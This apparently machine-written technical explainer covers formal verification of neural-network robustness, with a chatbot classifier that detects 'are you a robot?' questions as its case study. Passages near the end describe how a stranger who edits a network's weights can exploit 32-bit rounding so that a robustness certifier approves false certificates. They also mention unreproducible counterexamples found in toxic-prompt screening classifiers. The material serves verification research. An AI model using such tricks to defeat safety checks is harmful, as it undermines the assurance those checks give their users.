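# Formal verification of neural network robustness, and what a verified region of inputs means

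## What it means to verify a network over a region of inputs

Formally verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that its output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The best-known property is robustness, which means that a classifier gives the same label to an input and to every slightly altered version of it. These versions usually fill a continuous region with infinitely many points. Because they can't be checked one at a time, the proof has to cover the whole region. Researchers developed most of the methods for images, where every point in the space is a valid image, but most of the vectors a text classifier works on don't correspond to any sentence.

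### A classifier for one question

A chatbot may have to disclose that it is a machine whenever a user asks. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021) cites a bill California passed in 2018 that forbids bots to deceive people about being machines in order to sell something or sway a vote. The paper presents 6,800 utterances for training a classifier to recognize the different ways of asking "Are you a robot?" For 2,720 of them the chatbot should plainly disclose what it is, for 3,400 a disclosure would be out of place, and 680 are unclear. Many of the negative examples share words with the positive ones ("do you like robots?", "are you a doctor?"), so a classifier cannot succeed by spotting "robot" or "are you a".

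*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) used this dataset as a case study in formal proof. In its system, an embedding E turns a sentence into a vector of m numbers, ideally placing sentences with similar meanings close together. A network N then turns that vector into a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the label. The complete system is the composition N∘E.

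The proof covers only N, not E. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used in this yearly competition. In that version, N has only 30 input coordinates, one hidden layer of 128 units and two output scores, while E is Sentence-BERT, a far larger language model that produces sentence vectors.

### The robustness property

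Let S be a region of the embedding space and c the class that every point of S should receive. N is robust on S when

for every x in S and every class j other than c: N_c(x) > N_j(x),

where N_c(x) is the score of class c at the point x. An equivalent statement uses the margin h(x), the smallest of the differences N_c(x) − N_j(x). Robustness means that h(x) > 0 throughout S. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write it this way, taking as S the box of all points whose every coordinate lies within a distance ε of a given input. Robustness is one case of a more general form, which *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives as an implication: if x lies in a certain input set, the output lies in a certain output set.

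An example with two coordinates illustrates the definition. Suppose the margin for "this is a question about being a robot" is h(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, and S is the box with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.8. Three test questions have embeddings at (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.7). Their margins are 0.5, 0.6 and 1.1, so the classifier gets all three right. But the margin at the corner (0.5, 0.2) is −0.1, so the property is false over S. Raising the lower limit on x₂ to 0.4 makes the smallest margin in the box 0.3, at (0.5, 0.4), and the property then holds at every point. This is easy to check because a linear margin always has its minimum over a box at a corner. A real network's margin is nonlinear, so the verification algorithm has to bound it over the whole region.

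### Why tests and attacks fall short of proof

Accuracy is the percentage of a finite list of examples that the classifier labels correctly. The best model that Gros and colleagues trained, a version of the pretrained language model BERT, reached 95.5% on their main test set and 89.5% on 370 utterances they later gathered from new crowd workers. The phrasings it got wrong with high confidence included "r u an machine". We cannot tell from either percentage which other phrasings it would miss. The grammar the researchers used to generate their positive examples can produce more than 100,000 distinct strings, though most of the later ones are minor misspellings or edits of earlier ones.

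An attack is a search for inputs that the network misclassifies. The usual method in a continuous region, projected gradient descent, starts from some point, repeatedly steps in the direction that makes the classifier do worse, and moves the point back into the region whenever a step leaves it. A single misclassified point disproves robustness, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on that point. A search that finds no such point is much harder to interpret. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) argues that red-teaming, the practice of trying to break a system before real adversaries do, has the same limitation because it rules out only the attacks that somebody tried.

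Zhou and colleagues showed that a strong attack can find nothing in a region that contains a failure. They trained 26 small models to fail at chosen points and to resist attack everywhere else, then ran projected gradient descent with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, together with AutoAttack, a combination of several attack strategies. Their benchmark contains 206 failures that all these attacks missed. On the two models where they measured the distance, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from a point with the correct label, inside regions that extend 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction. Because the researchers planted these failures and kept only the ones that the attacks missed, the count doesn't indicate how often such failures occur in ordinary networks.

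Interest in the problem goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. *Reluplex* (2017) made proof practical for networks of some size. It is a solver for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. It was tested on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that issues turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 of them with a limit of about two minutes per check.

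### Three verdicts

A verifier takes the network N, a region S and a class c, and returns one of three verdicts:

- proved: every point of S gets the label c;
- counterexample found: some point of S gets another label, and the tool normally supplies the point;
- unknown: the time ran out, or the method was too coarse to decide.

The third verdict is hard to avoid because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast on every case. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) limits the exhaustive part of each query to 45 seconds, and in its main experiments between 1% and 5% of queries timed out, depending on the dataset.

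The verdict can depend heavily on the tool, as the competition results show. The text benchmark has 1,080 boxes, drawn from the chatbot classifier and a related network that recognises medical questions, and tools had 20 seconds for each box. The two best tools, Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN, settled every box, proving the property on 418 and finding counterexamples in the other 662. CORA, another verifier, proved 258, refuted 639 and left 183 open. CORA made no errors on this benchmark, so the property must be true on 160 of the boxes it left open, which is why an "unknown" result is not evidence against the network.

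A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts. *FAME* (2026) glosses these terms as "no false positives" and "no false negatives", where a positive is a proof. Neither quality guarantees a useful tool on its own. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines completeness more narrowly, as returning "true" for every true property, and observes that an ordinary attack is then complete if "found nothing" is read as "proved". Such an attack also accepts false properties. A sound but incomplete verifier can still be very useful, because its proofs are as reliable as any other verifier's and its only weakness is that it sometimes answers "unknown". *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal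 methods for fact-checking, describes that answer as "incomplete, never unsound".

The words for the verdicts vary, and sometimes they reverse. Many verifiers descend from satisfiability solvers, programs that look for values meeting a list of constraints. The user gives such a tool a description of a failure: a point in S at which some other class scores at least as high as c. SAT (satisfiable) then means that such a point exists, and UNSAT means that none does, so UNSAT is the good news. "True" and "false" are worse, since for Szász and colleagues "true" means that robustness holds, while for Casadio and colleagues it means that the region contains an input with the output the query asks about, which in a robustness query is a failure. (Elsewhere in the same work their verifier outputs 1 for a proof.)

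| Outcome | Satisfiability wording | Szász and colleagues | Casadio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every point gets the label c | UNSAT | true | false |
| Some point gets another label | SAT | false | true |
| Undecided | unknown or timeout | unknown | unknown |

### Three questions to ask of a proof

Suppose a verifier reports "proved" for a region around "Are you a robot?". This result should reassure the chatbot's designer only if the proof is correct, the region contains the sentences that users type, and the label is correct for those sentences.

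A verifier's result can also be incorrect, because verifiers are software and can have bugs. When Zhou and colleagues ran four well-known verifiers on their planted failures, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou each reported some of the false properties as proved. The first two shared a library that assumed a particular setting in average-pooling layers and computed wrong bounds without warning when the setting differed. Its developers have since fixed it. No tool gave a false proof on the plain fully connected ReLU networks, which is mildly reassuring because the chatbot classifier has that design. However, the 2026 competition penalised NeuralSAT on 86 of the 1,080 text boxes and nnenum on 54. Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results together with missing counterexamples, so these figures do not show how many proofs were false. The organisers test a counterexample by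 running the network on it, but they do not yet require a proof that a second program could check. They list this as a longer-term goal.

Even a bug-free verifier usually proves properties of an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. Computers round, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In double precision, under one standard rounding rule, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks whose behaviour changes with the machine that runs them, and all the verifiers they tested failed to detect the change. Such networks have to be built deliberately, and in an ordinary network rounding presumably matters only where the margin is close to zero.

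A correct proof about a region of vectors may cover few of the sentences it was meant to cover. This is because of the embedding gap, the mismatch between regions of the embedding space and the sentences they stand for. Casadio and colleagues note the extreme case, in which a verifier proves every region but none of them contains an unseen sentence. For example, a verified box around "Are you a robot?" might leave out "Am i texting to a real human?" Similarly, a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence. Kezins and colleagues found counterexamples in three classifiers that screen prompts for toxic content, but could not produce the offending prompts because they had no way to turn a vector back into text. Each of the 662 refuted boxes in the competition also contains a point with the wrong label, but this doesn't establish whether anyone could type a sentence that maps to that point.

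The label may also be wrong for some sentences inside the region. Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to reword "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and one of its outputs was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If E places this sentence inside the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it.

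In other cases people can reasonably disagree about the label. Gros and colleagues needed a rubric of more than 35 categories for their edge cases. They labelled "are you a nice person?" as a request for disclosure but "are you a nice robot?" as unclear, because the second user may already know they are talking to a robot and be asking whether it is nice. Casadio and colleagues merged the unclear examples into the positive class as a precaution. A proof that every point around "are you a nice robot?" gets the positive label is therefore a success under the merged labels, but would establish an error under the original three.

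## How a verifier proves that a whole region gets one label

A verifier takes the region and its label as given, without checking whether they suit the sentences involved. It tries to show that the margin, which is the score of the given label minus the highest score of any other class, is positive at every point of the region. Most verifiers do this by computing a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. A positive bound proves that every point gets the label, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive. Methods differ in how close their bound comes to the true minimum and in how much computation they need.

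A network with one input and two hidden ReLU units is enough to compare them. Let x lie between −1 and 1. Unit A outputs ReLU(x), unit B outputs ReLU(x − 0.5), and the margin is

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.2.

For x below 0, both units output 0 and y is 0.2. Between 0 and 0.5, only unit A is active, and y rises to 0.7. Above 0.5, both units grow at the same rate, so y stays at 0.7. The minimum is 0.2, so the property y > 0 is true. With one input, we can see this by drawing a graph. The chatbot classifier has too many inputs for that, so a verifier has to work from the weights.

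### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input and computes both limits for every later unit, layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the lower limit uses the lower limit of each value with a positive weight and the upper limit of each value with a negative weight. The upper limit does the reverse. For a ReLU, the method applies ReLU to both limits. The final interval must contain the margin.

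In the example, unit A receives a value in [−1, 1] and outputs a value in [0, 1]. Unit B receives a value in [−1.5, 0.5] and outputs a value in [0, 0.5]. The lower bound on y is 0 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, so intervals do not prove the property.

The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. It loses precision because it treats the units as independent. y could reach −0.3 only if unit A output 0, which requires x ≤ 0, while unit B output 0.5, which requires x = 1. In a deep network, such impossible combinations accumulate from layer to layer. Developers can reduce this imprecision by training a network to have tight intervals, and Ladner and colleagues describe competition benchmarks that include networks trained this way.

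### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation, the basis of the CROWN and DeepPoly methods, bounds each unit by straight lines instead of constants, so the bound still depends on the input. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, set out the usual lines for a ReLU. The verifier first finds limits l and u on the value a that enters the unit. If l ≥ 0 the output is simply a, and if u ≤ 0 it is 0. Only an unstable unit, one with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation:

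αa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The verifier works backwards from the margin, replacing each unit with its lower line if the unit's weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative, until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function that never exceeds the margin inside the region. If the region is a box, the function's minimum is at a corner.

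Unit A has a positive weight in the example, so its lower line αx applies. Unit B has a negative weight, and its upper line works out as 0.25x + 0.25. Together they give

y ≥ αx − (0.25x + 0.25) + 0.2 = (α − 0.25)x − 0.05.

With α = 0 the minimum over the region is −0.3, no better than intervals. With α = 1 it is −0.8, which is worse. At α = 0.25 the x terms cancel and the bound is −0.05. A badly chosen slope gives a weaker bound, but the bound is still valid. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent, and the α in its name stands for them.

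The method takes more computation than intervals because the verifier repeats the backward substitution for every unit whose limits it needs. For L layers of n units, this takes on the order of L²n³ multiplications, compared with Ln² for intervals. Graphics processors (GPUs) do this arithmetic quickly.

The example also shows a limit of linear relaxation. Even a linear-programming solver, which can require ReLU(x) ≥ 0 and ReLU(x) ≥ x at the same time, can't prove a bound better than −0.05. It reaches that value at x = 0 by giving unit B an output of 0.25, when the real output there is 0. Methods that approximate each unit separately face this limit, which researchers call the convex relaxation barrier.

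A bound that relates several units to one another can overcome the barrier. ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds ReLU(x), so y is at least 0.2, which completes the proof. But computing such joint bounds for all units is slow, so Shmuel and Katz compute them for a small subset chosen by rules of thumb. They added this method to Marabou, a verifier descended from Reluplex, and tested it on fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits. Marabou then solved 49% more queries and took 17% less time.

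### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set of points written as a centre plus a sum of terms, each with its own variable ranging from −1 to 1. The verifier computes weighted sums without losing precision by adding up the coefficients of each variable, so contributions from variables that units share can cancel. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier encloses the graph between two parallel lines and adds a new variable to represent the gap between them.

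Write the input as x = e₀. The usual choice of lines has slope u/(u − l) and gives

- unit A: 0.25 + 0.5e₀ + 0.25e₁
- unit B: 0.0625 + 0.25e₀ + 0.1875e₂
- y: 0.3875 + 0.25e₀ + 0.25e₁ − 0.1875e₂

The zonotope bounds y between −0.3 and 1.075. Intervals give −0.3 and 1.2, so the zonotope improves only the upper bound. It loses precision because the lower line must be parallel to the upper one. For unit A, the lower line is 0.5x, which falls to −0.5 at x = −1, where the real output is 0. Using lines of slope 0.25 for unit A would have given a lower bound of −0.05 again.

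Each unstable unit adds a variable, and every later unit needs a coefficient for it, so memory use grows with the number of unstable units. The competition tools CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes. Two others, nnenum and NNV, use star sets, which also put linear constraints on the variables. Star sets can therefore describe the effect of a ReLU exactly, but they require more computation.

### Exact encodings

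Another approach is to write the ReLU down exactly, as constraints, and give a general-purpose solver the job of finding a failure. Mixed-integer programming does this with a variable d for each unstable unit, which must be 0 or 1. If a enters the unit and z leaves it, the constraints are

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ ud, z ≤ a − l(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces z = a, and setting d = 0 forces z = 0. The solver then minimises the margin. The two units in the example have four combinations of active and inactive, but one is impossible because unit B cannot be active while unit A is inactive. The other three have minimum margins of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7, so the exact minimum is 0.2.

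To avoid trying all the combinations, a solver first lets each d take fractional values, which gives the same bound of −0.05 as linear relaxation, and then fixes them one at a time. Tight limits l and u help a great deal, because a unit needs no d if l and u rule out a change of sign in its input. Many tools therefore run a faster method first to compute these limits.

Reluplex and Marabou use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical search with a solver for arithmetic. They ask whether any point has y ≤ 0. The procedure treats a and z as separate variables and runs roughly as follows:

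1. Find values that satisfy all the linear constraints, ignoring the requirement that z = ReLU(a).
2. Look for a unit that breaks this requirement, and repair it by changing a or z.
3. If the same unit keeps needing repairs, split the problem in two, with a ≤ 0 and z = 0 in one branch and a ≥ 0 and z = a in the other.
4. Report a counterexample if every requirement holds, or a proof if every branch ends in a contradiction.

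In the example, the solver might start from x = 0 with unit A at 0 and unit B at 0.25, which gives y = −0.05. Unit B should output 0 at that input, and correcting it raises y to 0.2, which violates y ≤ 0. The solver therefore splits on unit B. If B is inactive, y equals ReLU(x) + 0.2, which is at least 0.2. If B is active, x is at least 0.5, so A is also active and y is 0.7. Both branches contradict y ≤ 0, so the property holds. NeuralSAT adds a technique from logic solvers. After a contradiction, it records the combination of active and inactive units that caused it and later skips that combination.

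Exact encodings lose no precision as long as the solver's arithmetic is exact, but the search can grow exponentially with the number of unstable units. Szász and colleagues add that these solvers are complicated programs and that some of their heuristics can break soundness.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound gets exact answers from quickly computed bounds by splitting the problem into pieces. The verifier first computes a lower bound for the whole region. It can stop if the bound is positive, which proves the property, or if an attack finds a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the problem in two and treats each half the same way. It can divide the range of an input, or consider separately the cases where a hidden unit is active and inactive. The property is proved once every piece has a positive bound.

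If the verifier splits the example at x = 0.5, plain intervals are enough to complete the proof. On the left half, unit B outputs 0, so y is at least 0 − 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. On the right half, unit A outputs at least 0.5 and unit B at most 0.5, so y is again at least 0.2. If the verifier splits at x = 0 instead, intervals still give a lower bound of −0.3 on the right half, and only linear relaxation reaches 0.2 there.

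α,β-CROWN combines linear relaxation with this kind of splitting. When it assumes that a hidden unit is active or inactive, the assumption restricts the inputs in a way that a box can't express. The tool adds the restriction to the linear bound with an adjustable weight, the β of its name. Because everything reduces to the same backward substitution, a GPU can process many pieces together. For smaller networks α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming.

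Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because the network is linear once every unit's state is known, and its minimum is then easy to compute exactly. But the chatbot classifier's 128 hidden units allow up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of states, about 3 × 10³⁸. In practice, the bounds determine the state of many units without splitting, and many combinations are impossible, which is how the best tools could decide every text box within 20 seconds.

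The difficulty of proving a property can depend more on the number of unstable units than on the function the network computes. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a program called ReluSplitter to rewrite a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units. Because the function is unchanged, the same properties hold, but they are harder to prove.

### Why a complete verifier still answers "unknown"

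A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time. If it hits a time limit first, some pieces of the region may have neither a positive bound nor a known counterexample. The verifier then returns "unknown", because any of those pieces could contain a failure, which would make a reported proof false.

Ladner and colleagues report results for α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness properties and timed out on 2,994 of them, about 5%. The timeout rate was 6.6% for one classifier of small colour photographs and 14.3% for a wider version of the same design. The competition used 60 of these properties, deliberately including some that had timed out, and no tool settled more than 38.

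### What the tools could do in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 properties in 24 benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists 16 main-track benchmarks for the previous year. α,β-CROWN finished first in both years. The table shows the four best tools of 2026 and SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline.

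| Tool | Main technique | Proved | Counterexamples | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear relaxation with branch and bound | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | several kinds of bound with branch and bound | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes with branch and bound | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with approximate bounds | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
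| SuperSimple | an attack, then linear relaxation without branching | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

SuperSimple found most of the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found but little more than a quarter of the proofs, which gives a rough idea of how much branching helps. Part of the gap in proofs may come from benchmarks that SuperSimple could not handle at all. Even on the text boxes, where it found all 662 counterexamples, it proved only 161 of the 418 true properties. Vibecheck's two developers produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

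The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of the regions allow only a few pixels to vary. It proved 123 of 200 properties for two small vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The designers of the transformer benchmark had removed every property that simple bounds could prove, so only harder ones were left.

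### False proofs from software bugs

A false proof is hard to catch because usually nobody knows the right answer. When two competition tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported failure only if the tool reporting it supplies a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof goes unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues recall that in 2023 Marabou reported proofs for the entire vision-transformer benchmark. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

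Something similar could have happened undetected in 2026. ACT, a tool that came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. It received no penalty because no other tool produced a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had already removed the properties that a strong attack could refute, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound tools. ACT's result may be correct, but the competition offers little evidence either way.

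Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench, the collection of planted failures described earlier, for this situation. Each failure is a random point in the box, away from the centre, that they trained the network to mislabel. They kept the margin of the error small because a large margin made the failure easier for attacks to find. Training against the newest attack tended to undo the network's resistance to older ones, so they trained against attacks from several recent rounds at once. They also added regions with no planted failure so that developers could not assume every property was false.

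The 2026 competition included 60 properties in this style. SuperSimple, which attacks with projected gradient descent, found no counterexamples to them. α,β-CROWN found 45, presumably because splitting the region exposed failures that a direct attack misses. Another benchmark has known answers because it is built from 100 random logic formulas, half of which have a solution. Each formula is turned into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution.

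Bugs can also occur outside the bounding algorithm. Agate, an early-stage tool, received 955 penalties, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Until this year, each tool also needed its own parser for the files that define the regions, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. The 2026 format has a formal grammar and comes with ready-made parsers.

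A more thorough remedy is to prove the verifier's own code correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for the partitioning engine of a verifier called VeRAPAk, using the program-proving language Dafny. The partitioning engine is a sensible choice because if the pieces of a partition do not cover the whole region, a verifier can prove every piece and still miss a failure in the gap. The rest of VeRAPAk's code would also have to be proved correct before its verdicts carried the same assurance.

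### Counterexamples close to the boundary

Rounding makes a counterexample awkward to check when it lies near the boundary of a property. Suppose the property in the example were y > 0.19995, which is true because y never falls below 0.2. If the organisers allowed an error of 0.0001 in the output, x = 0 would still pass as a counterexample. The rules could then accept both one tool's proof of the property and another tool's counterexample to it.

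Earlier competitions allowed a tolerance of this kind. In 2026, as Ladner and colleagues explain, the input had to lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers ran the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output broke the property exactly, the counterexample was valid and could show that another tool's proof was false. If the output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still got credit, but the counterexample did not count against other tools. The fixed environment makes the verdict repeatable, but it also rounds, so a borderline case could come out differently on another machine.

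### Rounding in the deployed network

A verifier's own arithmetic can also have rounding errors, so careful verifiers round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Their intervals then contain the exact real-number result, but Szász and colleagues prove that the intervals can still exclude the output the network produces on a computer. In the earlier example with 2⁵³, a verifier that subtracts before adding the 1 gets the interval [1, 1], but a computer that adds first outputs 0.

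To cover the deployed network, the verifier would need information about which orders of operations can occur, and on parallel hardware the order can change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues know of no method that is sound in that setting. Exact arithmetic inside the verifier doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds its results.

Murray (2026) measured how much this matters for proofs that use a Lipschitz constant, in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most Ld. So if the margin at a point exceeds Lε, it stays positive everywhere within distance ε of that point. The constant depends only on the weights, so a certifier can compute it once and then check each input in milliseconds.

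The method loses precision because L has to cover the steepest change anywhere in the network. In the worked example, each layer can stretch a distance by a factor of √2, which gives L = 2. The margin at x = 0 is 0.2, so the method certifies only inputs within 0.1 of that point, although y is positive everywhere.

Rounding errors can make a certificate false despite this caution. Murray tested a certifier that other researchers had proved correct and that computes with exact fractions. All three of its image classifiers had false certificates when they ran in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Those certificates were for distances between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. A search over ordinary images found no false certificate at the usual distances, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits.

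The results changed when an adversary could edit the weights. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and made the output layer subtract the effect. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, so the certificates stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic the rounding errors grow about a millionfold. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. On a classifier of colour photographs altered in the same way, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss failures.

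Murray calculates how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the region and requires that much extra margin. The new check rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it rejected few valid ones except on the colour photographs. Murray proved the underlying theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the experiments used a separate, unverified Python program. The results suggest that rounding at these distances is a small risk for a developer who trains an ordinary classifier and a larger one for someone who downloads weights from a stranger.

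Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network instead of a mathematical description of it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems, with 900 seconds for each. Most of the verdicts were inconclusive and 3% were wrong. The most successful tool, CBMC, got 371 right. For now, these tools are well behind the specialised ones.

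### Proofs that a second program checks

If a verifier outputs a proof along with its verdict, a smaller program can check the proof, and users no longer have to trust the verifier. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind built in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every proof. TorchLean represents a network as a graph of operations with one precise mathematical meaning, and uses the same graph to run the network and to prove things about it. This removes a common source of error, in which a developer converts a network to another file format and the verifier then analyses a slightly different network from the one that runs.

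TorchLean can compute interval and linear bounds itself, or it can check a certificate from an outside tool such as α,β-CROWN. The certificate contains the limits on each unit, the chosen slopes and any assumptions about which units are active. TorchLean recomputes the steps and accepts the certificate only if the results match. A wrong certificate should fail this check, so the outside tool doesn't have to be free of bugs.

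TorchLean has so far proved only 6 of 30 robustness properties of a digit classifier using linear bounds, and none using interval bounds. An outside tool with optimised slopes verified 13, but George and colleagues do not count those results as trusted until Lean has replayed them. For a simpler linear classifier of 8-by-8-pixel digits, Lean certified 318 of 360 test images, at about 0.03 milliseconds each.

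Even the 6 proofs depend on some unchecked arithmetic, because the replay uses Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which the kernel cannot check. TorchLean also includes a model of 32-bit arithmetic defined bit by bit inside Lean. The kernel can check this model, but it is very slow. One stage of training a small controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with this model.

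## Regions defined by distance, and why few of their points are sentences

Someone has to choose a region before a verifier can check it. The simplest choice is every point within a fixed distance ε of a known input. Casadio and colleagues call such regions geometric subspaces because defining them requires no knowledge of what a sentence means.

### Balls and cubes

For an input x̂ and a measure of distance ‖·‖, the ε-ball around x̂ is the set

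B(x̂, ε) = {x : ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε}.

Its shape depends on the measure, which mathematicians call a norm. Four are common:

- ℓ∞, the largest difference in any single coordinate;
- ℓ₂, the ordinary straight-line distance;
- ℓ₁, the sum of the differences over all coordinates;
- ℓ₀, the number of coordinates that differ at all (not strictly a norm, though researchers often treat it as one).

The points (0.50, 0.50) and (0.53, 0.46) are 0.04 apart under ℓ∞, 0.05 under ℓ₂, 0.07 under ℓ₁ and 2 under ℓ₀.

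Under ℓ∞, the ball is a box with equal sides, called the ε-cube. It contains every x with x̂ⱼ − ε ≤ xⱼ ≤ x̂ⱼ + ε in each coordinate j. It is popular partly because verifiers accept boxes directly as input.

The choice of norm matters more as the number of coordinates grows. With 30 coordinates, the corners of the cube are √30 ≈ 5.5 times as far from the centre as the middles of its faces, and the ℓ₂ ball with the same ε fills only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the cube's volume. A reported ε of 0.05 therefore means little unless the norm is also reported.

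### Small distances and large changes in images

If each coordinate is the brightness of a pixel, the ε-cube contains every picture in which each pixel is lighter or darker than in the original by at most ε. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, note that such regions work reasonably well for images. When ε is small enough, a person sees the same thing in every picture in the cube.

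With a larger ε this stops being true. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined a classifier of handwritten digits with a proof that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could make it give a wrong label. One researcher edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit, and the team showed the results to human judges. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new digit. The classifier agreed with the judges on only 12% of the images. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label for images that now showed a different digit.

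Two inputs can also be far apart and still show the same thing. Moving a digit a few pixels to the left doesn't change which digit it is, but it turns some black pixels white, which is about the largest change possible in ℓ∞ distance. ℓ₂ distance can be misleading too. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of exactly the same ℓ₂ size to the original photograph, and the noise was invisible.

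A better distance would solve both problems, but it would be very hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Anyone with an aligned distance could classify every input correctly by taking one labelled example of each class and giving each new input the label of the nearest example.

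### Points without sentences

Text adds a difficulty that images don't have, because almost every point in an ε-ball is the embedding of no text, let alone of a sensible sentence. A text is a finite string of characters from a finite alphabet, so all possible texts could be written in one endless numbered list. Their embeddings can be listed the same way, and a list of points has no volume, however long it is. Flinkow and colleagues warn that a ball around one sentence may contain no other valid sentence.

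For the same reason, the embedding E has no inverse. Most vectors do not correspond to any text, and some correspond to more than one. Casadio and colleagues left changes of letter case out of their experiments because such changes do not alter the vector.

Similar problems arise when the classifier works on word vectors. A text of l words, with d numbers for each word, becomes a point with l × d coordinates. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) distinguishes robustness over the whole ball from robustness over only the points in it that are made of real word vectors. The first implies the second, but not the reverse. Suppose that each word had one coordinate, with "film" at 0.50 and "movie" at 0.53, and that the classifier went wrong only between 0.51 and 0.52. Swapping the two words would be safe, but no verifier could prove robustness over the interval from 0.50 to 0.53,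 because the classifier fails at points in that interval that don't correspond to any word.

Verification can also succeed on a region that leaves out most of what people would write. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska give the example of "the movie was good". A ball of word vectors around it can cover "the film was nice", which replaces words one for one, but not "an enjoyable thriller", which has fewer words. A sentence embedding removes this obstacle by giving both texts vectors of the same length, but those vectors may not be close together.

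### Unlike sentences close together

In its mathematical sense, the embedding gap refers to points that correspond to no sentence. Casadio and colleagues also use the term in a linguistic sense, for any distortion that E introduces, such as placing sentences with different meanings close together.

The linguistic gap comes from how word embeddings are learned. Many embeddings derive a word's vector from the words that tend to appear around it, and "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that their vectors can therefore be close together, which is a problem for a classifier meant to distinguish praise from complaint.

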